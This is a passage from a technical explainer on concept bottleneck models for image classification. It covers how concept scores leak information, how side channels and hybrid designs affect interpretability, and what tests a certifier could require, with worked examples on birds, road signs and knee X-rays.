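| Removal, then ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Removal, then CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Simply removing the background concepts made the first model worse. It had only about 10 to 30 concepts, and Enouen and Galhotra suspect it had relied too little on the useful ones and too much on the background. With "beach", "sea" and "lake" removed, ordinary retraining led the model to use other background concepts, "water" for water birds and "bamboo" for land birds.

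CBDebug, their own method, changes the training data as well. It takes the scores for the deleted concepts as a record of each picture's background, then shuffles the labels to create a second dataset in which background and bird have nothing to do with each other. A classifier estimates the probability η that a given pairing comes from the shuffled data, and the picture gets the weight

η / (1 − η).

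A water bird on water is typical of the original data, so η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. For a water bird on grass, η might be 0.9 and the weight 9. The method also blends pictures of unwanted concepts, such as bamboo, into the low-weight pictures to break the usual pairing.

The gains are modest. There are only two classes, so 51.9% on the worst group is close to chance, and the results varied a lot from run to run. Enouen and Galhotra froze the part of the word-based model that computes the concept scores and retrained only the label predictor, so if the "hooked beak" score partly responded to water before, it still does. The reweighting also works only if the "beach" score tracks beaches, which is in doubt.

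### Tests a certifier could ask for

The most informative pictures separate concepts that usually occur together, such as a circle with a red border or a triangle without one. The certifier can first ask for a table of how often each pair of concepts occurs together in the training data, and then for test pictures of the rare combinations. By the earlier rule for trials without failure, 300 correct scores on one combination would show with 95% confidence that the error rate for that combination is below about 1%.

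Ten concepts form 45 pairs, and each pair has two combinations that break the usual correlation between its concepts. At 300 pictures per combination, a full set would need 90 × 300 = 27,000 pictures, or fewer if some pictures serve several pairs. For 112 concepts there are 12,432 such combinations, many of them impossible, such as a bird with two different bill shapes. A reviewer would have to concentrate on the strongest correlations and on the concepts that most influence the decision, which she can identify from the label predictor if it is simple.

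Results for each combination matter more than the average. Before any treatment, the word-based model on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 63.5%, but only 25.8% on its worst group.

Where no photographs of a combination exist, developers can edit one concept in an existing picture and compare the scores before and after. Replacing the concept is generally better than erasing it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which tests explanations from language models, notes that a model may infer a deleted detail from related ones, such as a person's race from her name. If the text states a different race, the model is more likely to use the stated one. For a road sign, this suggests repainting the red border blue. The "red border" score should then drop, and the "triangular shape" score should not change.

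Covering part of a sign tests whether the encoder reports features that aren't visible. When tape hides the border, a good encoder should give the border an uncertain score. If the score remains confident, the encoder is inferring the border from the rest of the sign. The certifier may accept that in a driving aid, but she should not let anyone present the score as an observation of the border.

All these tests need labels for each individual picture, preferably from annotators who don't know the class and can answer "not visible". Edited pictures need a control, because an encoder might react to traces of the editing. For example, developers can repaint a red border in the same red and check that the score doesn't change. They can also make real signs with the odd combinations and photograph them by the roadside in rain, low sun and clear weather.

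## Information leakage in concept scores

An encoder can recognise every concept correctly, even in rare combinations such as a circle with a red border, and still pass other information to the label predictor. A concept counts as present whenever its soft score is above 0.5, but the exact score can vary with something other than the concept, and the label predictor can use that variation.

Take a concept and a label that have nothing to do with each other, like separate tosses of two fair coins. Suppose an encoder gives these scores:

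| Concept | Label | Soft score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 0.9 | Present |
| Present | 0 | 0.8 | Present |
| Absent | 1 | 0.2 | Absent |
| Absent | 0 | 0.1 | Absent |

The rounded score always matches the true concept, so the encoder has a concept accuracy of 100%. But each soft score occurs with only one label, so a label predictor that outputs 1 for scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and 0 for the others, is always correct. If it received only the true concept, it would be correct half the time.

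That predictor has to be nonlinear, because its answer changes three times as the score rises. A weighted sum with a single cut-off gets at most three of the four cases right. But a linear predictor can still recover the label if a second score gives the same concept as a plain 1 or 0. The first score minus 0.7 times the second is then 0.2 whenever the label is 1 and 0.1 whenever it is 0.

Suppose the concept is "bone spurs" and label 1 means severe arthritis. The model's decision depends only on the score for spurs, but it has nothing to do with whether the knee has them. The model also calls knees without spurs severe, and it calls half of the knees with spurs mild. A radiologist who sees a knee with spurs, a high score for spurs, and a severe label would naturally conclude that the spurs were the reason.

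If the screen shows each concept as a blue or grey box, as in Bogani and colleagues' experiment, two knees with opposite grades can have identical boxes. Showing the scores would help little, because the reviewer would probably read 0.9 and 0.8 as degrees of confidence. A calibration test would suggest a problem, because every knee with a score of 0.8 has spurs, rather than 80% of them. But an encoder could almost pass that test by using 0.999 and 0.998. As logits, these are 6.9 and 6.2, which a label predictor can easily tell apart.

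### Leakage in bits

Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. In the example, the true concept and the rounded score each carry 0 bits about the label, while the soft score carries 1 bit, which is enough to determine the label.

Task leakage occurs when the score carries more information about the label than the true concept does:

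I(score; label) > I(concept; label).

Inter-concept leakage is the same excess with another concept in place of the label. The score for concept i then carries more about concept j than the true value of i does:

I(scoreᵢ; conceptⱼ) > I(conceptᵢ; conceptⱼ).

The comparison with the true concept matters because real concepts are related. A knee with spurs often has a narrowed joint too, so even a perfect spur score carries some information about narrowing. Ordinary uncertainty doesn't count as leakage either. If a score is a noisy reading of the concept, and the noise has nothing to do with the label, the score can't carry more information about the label than the concept does.

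Subtracting one quantity from the other can hide leakage when the encoder also makes mistakes. Suppose it misses many spurs and so loses half a bit about the grade, but gains half a bit by recognising the hospital. The difference is zero. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by asking how much the score adds for someone who already knows the true concepts:

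I(label; score | concepts) = H(label | concepts) − H(label | score, concepts).

H is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the terms after the bar are known. For the coins, H is 1 bit given the concept alone and 0 bits given both the concept and the score, so the leakage is 1 bit. For the hospital example, the leakage by this measure is half a bit.

Definitions of leakage vary. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines task leakage as I(label; input | concepts) > 0, meaning that the picture contains information about the label that the concepts miss. By that definition, the coin example has 1 bit of leakage even after rounding, because the picture still reveals the label. The paper says that controlled task leakage can be useful when the concepts are insufficient, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. A certifier who reads that a model is "free of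 leakage" should therefore ask which quantity the developers measured.

### Leakage nobody trained for

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that keeping the label away from the encoder isn't enough to prevent leakage. Withholding the label seemed a natural solution because Margeloiu and colleagues thought joint training encouraged leakage.

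They had a model classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed all fours and fives from the training and test images. Both concepts were always absent, so a predictor given their true values would be right only half the time. They trained the encoder on the concepts alone and froze it. A label predictor that used the encoder's scores reached 69% accuracy.

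The classifier's score carries the extra information because it depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". It therefore reflects how much the digit resembles a four, even when the digit clearly isn't one. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the score for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with a picture's position along the direction in which the pictures varied most. That position alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

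They repeated the task on the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with meaningless concepts. Each concept was defined by a random flat boundary through the space of possible pictures, and it counted as "present" for pictures on one side of that boundary.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
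| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that worked directly from the pixels got 99%. Mahinpei and colleagues treat the gap between the two columns, which grows from 3 points to 14, as the leakage. They also take the hard column as a sign that hard concepts can carry more information than intended. That is a fair warning about explanations, but some of this information isn't leakage in the sense defined above. A random boundary puts more sixes than sevens on one side, or the reverse, so even its true value gives some information about the digit.

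In another test, the input was a pair of numbers, and each pair belonged to exactly one of three concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The encoder identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time, yet a label predictor using its raw scores reached 95.9% accuracy. Passing the scores through a sigmoid reduced this to 89.5%, because the sigmoid distorted the layout of the data more than the raw scores did. The amount of leakage therefore depended on a technical choice that users would not hear about.

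This comparison is also the simplest test for a certifier. If a model predicts the label better from its scores than anyone could from the true concepts, the scores must contain information beyond those concepts. The ordinary CBM that Kalampalikis and colleagues trained on eight clothing concepts fails this test. Passing is only weak evidence against leakage, because leakage can also compensate for concept errors without raising accuracy above what the true concepts allow.

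### Scores that carry a missing concept

Joint training makes leakage worse when the concept list lacks something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and defined the label as "at least two of them are positive". They trained a CBM on only two of the three concepts, "the first is positive" and "the second is positive".

Those two concepts determine the label when they agree, but when they disagree the label depends on the third number, so knowing only the two concepts allows at most 75% accuracy. The CBM got over 90% when the weight on concept errors was low. Each of its two scores also encoded part of the missing concept. Given one case where the third number is positive and one where it is negative, either score alone ranks the two correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

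Supplying all three concepts reduced this mixing, but each score still predicted the other two concepts correctly about 65% of the time by the same measure. Leaving a spare, unnamed score for the missing concept didn't reliably work either, because in some runs the spare score picked up information about the two named concepts instead.

This affects anyone who reads the label predictor. The true rule treats the three numbers alike, but the model built on the mixed scores appeared to give the first concept more importance than it has. Mahinpei and colleagues also give the example of a model whose "increased tremors" score predicts Parkinson's disease well. That doesn't show that tremors and Parkinson's go together in the data, because the prediction may come from other information in the score.

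Concept whitening, which makes a layer's outputs uncorrelated, didn't prevent leakage in tests by Mahinpei and colleagues, who could predict any of their three concepts from any of the whitened outputs. Uncorrelated quantities can still determine each other. In the coin example, the correlation between score and label is only 0.14, although the score completely determines the label. The usual checks on whitening also reduce each concept's output to a single number, while the label predictor receives the full set of values.

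### How well leakage can be estimated

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real images, so researchers estimate them by training classifiers. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores. For each classifier, they average the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label and reverse the sign, which estimates the remaining uncertainty about the label. The difference between the two estimates is the estimated leakage.

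They tested the method on artificial data, where they could control how much extra information went into the scores. The estimates mostly fell as they reduced the leakage, as they should, but this doesn't show that the number of bits is correct. The choice of classifier mattered a lot. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, followed the trend best. Random forests, which also combine trees, often gave negative values, although leakage can't be less than zero. Noise and small datasets made the estimates less stable.

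The method underestimates leakage if the second classifier misses the pattern that a label predictor uses, so a result near zero doesn't prove that a model is free of leakage. It overestimates leakage if the first classifier makes poor use of the true concepts. In a preliminary test of jointly trained CBMs on artificial data, leakage fell as the weight on concept errors rose, as one would expect. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing the result by the maximum possible leakage, which would make models easier to compare but requires another classifier.

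Almudévar and colleagues withhold some known properties of the pictures from the model, such as the colour of a wall. They then estimate what share of the uncertainty about each property the concept scores remove, beyond what the named concepts already reveal. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects in a room, the share was 18.1% for a CBM and 45.5% for an ordinary network. On bird photographs it was 3.8% for both, so concept training did not reduce the leakage on average.

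Some of the withheld properties were unrelated to the label. On Shapes3D, a CBM's scores still removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the room's orientation, which does not help identify the shape. Networks keep some information only because nothing in their training makes them discard it.

Concept embedding models, a popular variant, represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, which leaves more room for other information. On MPI3D, another set of controlled pictures of objects, these models' scores removed 43.2% of the uncertainty about the withheld property that mattered for the label, compared with 35.0% for the ordinary network. Almudévar and colleagues credit Parisini and colleagues (2025) with a formal version of this criticism, which, like their own, is based on information theory.

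In practice, developers can't withhold a property that nobody has recorded, so Almudévar and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs only the scores and the concept annotations. One candidate, the Oracle Information Score, compares how strongly the scores are related to each other with how strongly the true concepts are related. Across five datasets, its ranking of the models agreed fairly well with the ranking by measured leakage (correlations of 0.66 to 0.90). Inter-concept leakage may therefore be a warning sign that the scores also contain information from outside the concept list.

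### Hard scores

Rounding completely removes the second message in the coin example, and Havasi and colleagues base their remedy on rounding. Their autoregressive model predicts each concept using the ones it has already predicted. It can represent that spurs make a narrowed joint more likely, for example, without needing soft scores to pass that relation to the label predictor. They also propose adding a side channel.

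In the variant that averages over combinations of concepts, the probabilities still affect the answer. With a single concept and a probability p that it is present, the output is

p · f(present) + (1 − p) · f(absent).

Extra information in p can only move the output between the two answers that f gives. In the coin example, a predictor f trained on the true concepts gives 0.5 in both cases, so the output is 0.5 whatever p is.

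In principle, the encoder's errors can themselves carry information. Suppose no bird in the data has wings that are both solid and striped, but the encoder marks both concepts as present for 2% of the pictures, all of one rare species. Each concept is still at least 98% accurate, and a label predictor can learn that "solid and striped" means that species.

The error rate limits how much a hard score can carry in this way. If the encoder gets a concept wrong in a share e of the pictures, the score holds at most

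H(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

bits beyond the true concept. At an error rate of 3% this is 0.19 bits. For one or two concepts that is a useful limit, but for 112 concepts the total comes to almost 22 bits, and it takes only 7.6 bits to pick one species out of 200. A low concept error therefore doesn't rule out leakage through errors when the list is long.

Makonnen and colleagues cite the 2021 experiments as showing that hard scores leak too, though less than soft ones. The test with random concepts doesn't isolate the pattern of errors, so it doesn't show how much a real model uses them. If an encoder never learns from the label, training doesn't reward it for making informative errors, although some may be informative by accident, like the resemblance of other digits to a four. Margeloiu and colleagues recommended combining hard scores with independent training for this reason.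 This combination lowers accuracy, and a developer of a traffic sign classifier would have to measure the loss on signs.

Rounding concept scores helps the reviewer even where errors still leak information. Any extra information must then appear as a wrong concept, such as "striped wings", which she can check against the photograph. She couldn't check whether an unrounded score should have been 0.8 or 0.9.

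In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart and colleagues keep soft scores by using Monte Carlo dropout. This method runs a network many times with random parts switched off and bases its confidence on how much the outputs vary. They report that these scores contain no leaked information. But the share of runs that predict "present" is still a number between 0 and 1, so a certifier should test it like any other soft score.

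### Minimal concept bottleneck models

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to a gap in the training objective, which doesn't require a score to be predictable from its concept. Their Minimal CBM adds that requirement. If zⱼ is the internal value for concept j before any conversion to a probability, training minimises

L_Y + β · Σⱼ L_C,ⱼ + γ · Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where tⱼ is a target that depends only on the concept. For a yes-or-no concept it is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The constants β and γ set the weight of the two concept terms.

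On the logit scale, the coin example's scores of 0.9 and 0.8 are about 2.2 and 1.4. Their penalties are 0.6 and 2.6, and training can reduce both by moving the values towards 3. As both approach 3, the difference that revealed the label disappears. The encoder also adds random noise to each value, which hides small differences that remain.

The table shows results for the strongest penalty. Leakage is the average share of uncertainty about withheld, label-relevant properties that is removed. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cats and aeroplanes, and AwA2 contains pictures of animals. The hard model is Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model.

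| Pictures | Leakage: CBM | Leakage: Minimal CBM | Label accuracy: CBM | Label accuracy: Minimal CBM | Label accuracy: hard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 89.9% |

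The first two rows show the same problem as the coin example on a larger scale. Every model identified every concept correctly, and the ordinary CBM got almost every label right. But the concepts are weak predictors of the label, which is the shape of the object, and without the extra information accuracy falls to between 25% and 30%. Someone who checked the ordinary CBM's concepts and decisions one by one would have found almost no errors, even though the concepts don't explain the decisions.

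These two tasks are extreme because Almudévar and colleagues withheld properties that the label depended on. The effects are milder on photographs. The hard bird model was only about two points less accurate than the ordinary CBM, which suggests that leakage accounts for a small part of the accuracy there, at least with these concepts. Measured leakage on birds fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, which is little more than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 most of the leakage remained, and Almudévar and colleagues concede that it is still difficult to remove completely for such varied images.

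The stronger penalty barely reduced concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds and from 98.1% to 97.6% on the animals, and stayed at 84.8% on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues therefore argue that the loss of label accuracy is not a defect, because the model has only stopped using information it shouldn't have had. A hospital that needs the accuracy may disagree, and some researchers defend leakage for that reason.

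A low leakage figure can also be misleading, because a small amount of leakage can be enough to determine most predictions. With a weaker penalty on Shapes3D, leakage was only 2.5%, but label accuracy was still 100%. A somewhat stronger penalty reduced leakage to 0.2% and accuracy to 32.2%.

The hard model's internal values still contained about as much information about the withheld properties as an ordinary CBM's (28.2% on MPI3D), but its label predictor received only the rounded concepts. A display for that model should therefore show the rounded concepts. The penalty added in a Minimal CBM reduces this information in the internal values themselves, so its soft scores are safer to show. Correcting a concept should also have a cleaner effect in a Minimal CBM, because overwriting the score no longer erases leaked information as well.

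Almudévar and colleagues derive the penalty from an upper limit on the information that a score carries about the picture beyond its concept. With their noise setting, the limit is half the average squared distance between the encoder's value before noise and its target, measured in natural units of information, or about 0.72 times that distance in bits. A certifier could also compute this limit from annotated test pictures without training any classifier, as long as the noise stays on when the model is in use. An average squared distance of 0.02 would limit the leakage to 0.014 bits per score. For 112 concepts, however, the limits would add up to 1.6 bits, which is still enough to determine a yes-or-no decision.

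## Incomplete concept sets and side channels

Even if no score leaks anything, the concept list limits how good a decision can be. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that must recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales. Suppose its only concepts are "four legs" and "long tail". A lizard and a salamander have both, so no label predictor can distinguish them from the concepts alone, although the skin in the picture would show which is the reptile.

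A concept set is complete if nothing else in the input helps to predict the label for someone who already knows the concepts. With Y for the label, X for the input and C for the true concepts, this means

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0.

If lizards and salamanders are equally common, the two concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, and the picture removes all of it, so I(Y; X | C) is 1 bit. Adding "scales" to the list reduces this to 0.

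Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, use a broader definition, under which a set is incomplete whenever H(Y | C) > 0. The two are related by

H(Y | C) = I(Y; X | C) + H(Y | X, C).

The last term is the uncertainty that remains given both the picture and the concepts, for example because radiologists disagree about the grade. Adding more concepts that describe the picture would not remove it.

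Espinosa Zarlenga thinks most real concept sets are incomplete. Annotating many concepts for every picture is expensive, and developers can't foresee every concept a task will need. Using a language model to suggest concepts doesn't solve the problem, because bottleneck models built that way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

The problem of incomplete concept sets does not appear in the standard test data. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) gave a linear classifier the true values of the usual 112 bird concepts, and it identified every bird correctly. This is possible because all birds of a species share the same concept labels. To study incompleteness on these data, researchers have to delete concepts first.

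### What missing concepts cost

Marcou and colleagues cut the bird concepts from 112 to 22 and the concepts for AwA2's animal pictures from 85 to 9. They then compared models with and without a side channel of 20 unnamed values that bypasses the concepts.

| What predicts the label | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
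| Strict CBM with hard scores | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| CBM with 20 unnamed values | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

On the animals, the model with a side channel did much better than the classifier that was given the true concepts, so the side channel's unnamed values must have carried information that the nine concepts lack.

The bird results are harder to interpret. The true values of the 22 concepts are enough for 84.9% accuracy, so the missing concepts account for a loss of about 15 points. The strict CBM lost another 37, apparently because it mispredicted concepts in the set. The species-level labels probably contribute to these errors. The side channel recovered about 20 points, but it could be making up for missing concepts or for mispredicted ones.

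Developers of language models face the same choice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that splits its internal state into known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. Without the remainder, concepts account for the whole state by construction, but the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, and the developers kept the remainder.

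### How side channels work

In a hybrid CBM, the encoder produces extra values alongside the concept scores, and the label predictor receives both. Training penalises errors in the concept scores but doesn't tie the extra values to any concept. With 22 concepts and 500 extra values, a reviewer can interpret only 22 of the 522 numbers the predictor uses.

A residual CBM can compute one score from the concepts and another, through a side channel, from the network's internal features, then add the two. In the invented arthritis example, a knee with spurs and a narrowed joint gets a concept score of 1.5, or a probability of 0.82. If the side channel contributes −2, the total falls to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so the model no longer classifies the knee as severe, although both concepts are present. A display could list the −2 as "other", so the radiologist would at least know that something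 outside the concepts had reversed the decision.

Concept embedding models hide the extra information inside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed them because they considered hybrids hard to interpret and unresponsive to corrections. The model handles each concept in four steps:

1. It computes two lists of numbers from the picture, c⁺ for the concept being present and c⁻ for its being absent.
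2. It uses both lists to estimate the probability p that the concept is present.
3. It mixes the lists in that proportion, giving p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻.
4. It passes the mixed list to the label predictor, together with those of the other concepts.

The reviewer sees p. She can correct a concept that she sees is present by setting p to 1, and the label predictor then receives only c⁺ for that concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also make such corrections at random during training, so that the model learns to use them.

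The lists depend on the picture, so the label predictor can receive different numbers for two pictures with the same p. Suppose p is 0.9 for "bone spurs" in two knees and c⁻ is (−1, 0) in both, but c⁺ is (2, 1) in one and (2, −1) in the other. The mixtures are then (1.7, 0.9) and (1.7, −0.9). The label predictor can grade the knees differently because their second numbers differ, but the display shows 0.9 for both. With 16 numbers per concept, the label predictor receives 352 numbers for 22 concepts.

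Debot and colleagues' rulebook model also has a side channel, because its selector uses the image to choose a rule. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) treats all these designs as versions of one model with three parts: a network that predicts concepts, a network that computes something else from the input, and a predictor that uses both.

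Nothing in the basic design makes the label predictor rely on the concepts over the unnamed values. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) tested hybrids on pictures of shapes whose concepts did not help predict the class. The hybrids did as well as an ordinary network, which suggests that they had learned to give the concepts little weight. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) warns that the unnamed values can also duplicate the named concepts. The label predictor may then use the duplicate of a concept such as "bone spurs" instead of the concept's own score.

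Raman and colleagues found that encoders still responded to the wrong part of a picture even when a side channel gave other information its own path. In encoders with five or seven layers, changes outside a concept's own region could move its score almost from one extreme to the other.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage and learn to control it. His definition of leakage includes information that reaches the label predictor through a side channel. If the concept set is incomplete, a model can be accurate only by using information that the true concepts don't contain. He assumes that interpretability doesn't justify a large loss of accuracy, and cites user studies in support. He therefore proposes aiming for what he calls benign leakage, which has to meet two conditions.

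The first is sufficiency. Writing R for the part of the layer that doesn't stand for any named concept, it requires

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

R should contain all the information in the picture that helps predict the label but is missing from the concepts. For the lizard and the salamander, one unnamed value indicating whether the animal has scales would be enough.

The second condition, localisation, concerns the named part of the layer. If C̄ᵢ is the part that a person overwrites when she corrects concept i, then

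I(Y; C̄ᵢ | everything else in the layer) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | the other true concepts).

The spur score should add as much information about the grade to the rest of the layer as the true presence of spurs adds to the other true concepts. If the unnamed values already contained a copy of the spur score, the score would add nothing, and this condition would fail whenever spurs matter to the grade.

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. For each training picture, the model computes its unnamed values as usual, but the annotated concepts replace all its concept scores. Training then penalises any error in the label:

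L_int = average of L_Y(f(true concepts, R), y).

Because the label predictor already has the true concepts, R can reduce this error only by adding something to them. For a label predictor that makes the best possible use of its inputs, the lowest achievable error is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the error maximises I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that a correction changes only the named part of the layer.

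There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that it occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the supplied concepts is simpler than encoding the same information again in the unnamed values. To test this, he set aside 22 internal units in an otherwise ordinary network and trained it on the birds. The new term overwrote these units with the true concepts, but nothing penalised the network for predicting the concepts badly. The units still came to track the concepts. A picture with a given concept got a higher value than one without it about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes the conjecture plausible, though it doesn't measure localisation directly.

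The two conditions for benign leakage guarantee less than the word "benign" suggests. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, have since proved that a model can meet both conditions and still make worse predictions after a correction. The conditions also don't distinguish good evidence from bad. If knowing which hospital took an X-ray helps predict the grade beyond what the concepts and the rest of the image reveal, sufficiency requires the unnamed values to carry that information too. A model with benign leakage can therefore still grade knees partly by hospital.

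Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside because all neural networks can learn them. A certifier can't set them aside so easily, because a strict bottleneck with hard scores leaves far less room for shortcuts than 500 unnamed values do, even though the encoder's errors can still carry some information.

### The test with 22 bird concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's main comparison uses 22 bird concepts from 7 of the 28 attribute groups. The leaky model is a hybrid with 500 unnamed units, trained with the new term, and the strict model is an independently trained CBM.

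The hybrid identified 73.31% of the birds and the strict model 47.61%. The two models were about equally good at scoring pictures with a concept above pictures without it (a ROC-AUC of 93.65% for the hybrid and 93.90% for the strict model).

He also compared how the two models use the concepts. Both have linear label predictors, so he listed the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the strict model had 4.31 of the five in common. Two strict models trained from different random starting points had 4.45 in common, and he found that the difference was not statistically significant. A hybrid trained without the new term had only 2.01 in common with the strict model. The pattern held for lists of other lengths.

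Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a well-trained hybrid should count as interpretable if the strict model does. The hybrid is no worse by the usual measures, and he considers most objections to leakage in incomplete settings unfalsifiable because the critics don't say what they mean by "interpretable". That complaint is reasonable, but a certifier can answer it precisely by asking how much of each decision came through the unnamed units, which the overlap in weights does not measure.

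Many small weights can together contribute more to a score than a few large ones. Suppose that for some species, five named concepts have weights of 2 and 500 unnamed units have weights of 0.1. If every value lies between 0 and 1, the named concepts can contribute at most 10 to the score and the unnamed units up to 50, even though the five largest weights all belong to named concepts.

The size of an unnamed unit's weight is also a poor measure, on its own, of how much the unit affects decisions. If the encoder doubles an unnamed value and the label predictor halves its weight, every decision stays the same, but the unit drops down the ranking. This rescaling is possible because the hybrid's unnamed values have no fixed range, unlike the named scores, which are probabilities.

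The accuracies suggest that the unnamed units matter a great deal. The hybrid must have correctly identified at least 25.7% of the test birds that the strict model got wrong. The two models' concept scores were about equally good, so most of that gain presumably came through the unnamed units. For those birds, a list of the most heavily weighted concepts would leave out much of why the hybrid did better.

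The weights do show that the training matters, and Marcou and colleagues found the same with a different design. When they gave their model 500 unnamed values and left out the new term, correcting the concepts hardly changed its accuracy, so the label predictor made little use of them. With the term, corrections improved accuracy considerably. A certifier who is told that a product is a "hybrid concept bottleneck" should therefore ask how the developers trained it.

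The new term may not be enough on its own. Espinosa Zarlenga repeated his experiments on four other datasets, including one with 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 pictures of each. On that dataset, he randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed units during training to stop the model from memorising pictures and to encourage it to use the concepts.

### Partial explanations

Critics object that a person can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete concept set can't fully explain any model's predictions, whether or not the model leaks. Experts also give partial reasons for their judgements, and people find these useful. If the explanations are partial either way, he sees no argument for choosing the less accurate model.

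The reply treats two different gaps as the same. A strict version of the reptile classifier with only "four legs" and "long tail" has to give the lizard and the salamander the same answer. If it calls both reptiles, its explanation is "four legs and a long tail", which is a poor reason but includes everything the label predictor used. A zoologist would see at once that the model can't distinguish the two animals.

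A hybrid version can correctly classify the lizard as a reptile and the salamander as a non-reptile by using an unnamed value that responds to scales. Its decisions are better, but its display shows the same two concepts for both animals and omits the value that separates them. The display would look exactly the same if that value responded instead to the rocks that lizards tend to sit on.

The strict model's explanation therefore leaves out facts about the animal, but this doesn't make it less faithful. The hybrid's explanation is less faithful because it leaves out part of the model's own computation. The strict model has this advantage only if its scores don't leak, and its encoder is just as opaque as the hybrid's.

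An unlimited side channel also prevents a certifier from proving limits on the model's decisions. In the strict arthritis predictor, a knee without a narrowed joint can score at most −0.5, so the model provably never calls such a knee severe. A side channel that could add 3 to any score invalidates that proof. Developers of a residual CBM could restore it by capping the side channel's contribution at, say, 0.4 in either direction. The highest possible score without narrowing would then be −0.1. The cap would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, but the certifier would know in advance how much the side channel can change a score.

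Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is strongest where the strict model is too inaccurate to use. Nobody would approve a classifier that gets more than half of its cases wrong just because its mistakes are easy to follow. In that case, developers can look for the missing concepts before resorting to a side channel. Marcou and colleagues describe earlier work that adds unnamed directions to a model and then tries to match them with further concepts that people can name. Each match lets a reviewer see more of the computation.

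### Measuring the side channel

Debot and Marra propose a direct test of how much a model depends on its side channel. They run it twice on each picture, once normally and once with the side channel's output replaced by a value that doesn't depend on the picture, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of pictures for which the decision stays the same. The share of decisions that change is

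1 − SIS.

Suppose the decision changes for 120 of 1,000 test knees. The SIS is 88%, and the side channel was decisive for 12% of the knees. Debot and Marra also give a formula for the margin of error. With n independent test cases, the chance that the measured score is off by ε or more is at most

2 · e^(−2nε²).

They state that 1,000 cases give a 95% margin of 2 percentage points, but their formula gives about 4.3 points, so the true share for the knees could be from about 8% to 16%. A 2-point margin would take about 4,600 cases.

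When Debot and Marra applied the test to five designs, models trained only for accuracy had low scores. These included some models that didn't need a side channel, as their concepts were complete and their label predictor was flexible enough to use them. Adding a penalty for decisions that depend on the side channel raised the scores, and developers can set the penalty's strength.

The penalty can lower accuracy only slightly. For a model with a linear label predictor on celebrity pictures, accuracy was 84.94% without it and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed units before the penalty was added, and to concepts such as "grey hair" afterward.

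Ignoring the side channel sometimes reduces accuracy much more. In adding two handwritten digits, the concepts are complete, but a weighted sum can't express the rule. Linear models could either be accurate and depend entirely on the side channel, or ignore it and be very inaccurate. A low score can therefore mean that the label predictor is too simple, and adding concepts wouldn't necessarily help. A developer would do better to try a more flexible predictor first.

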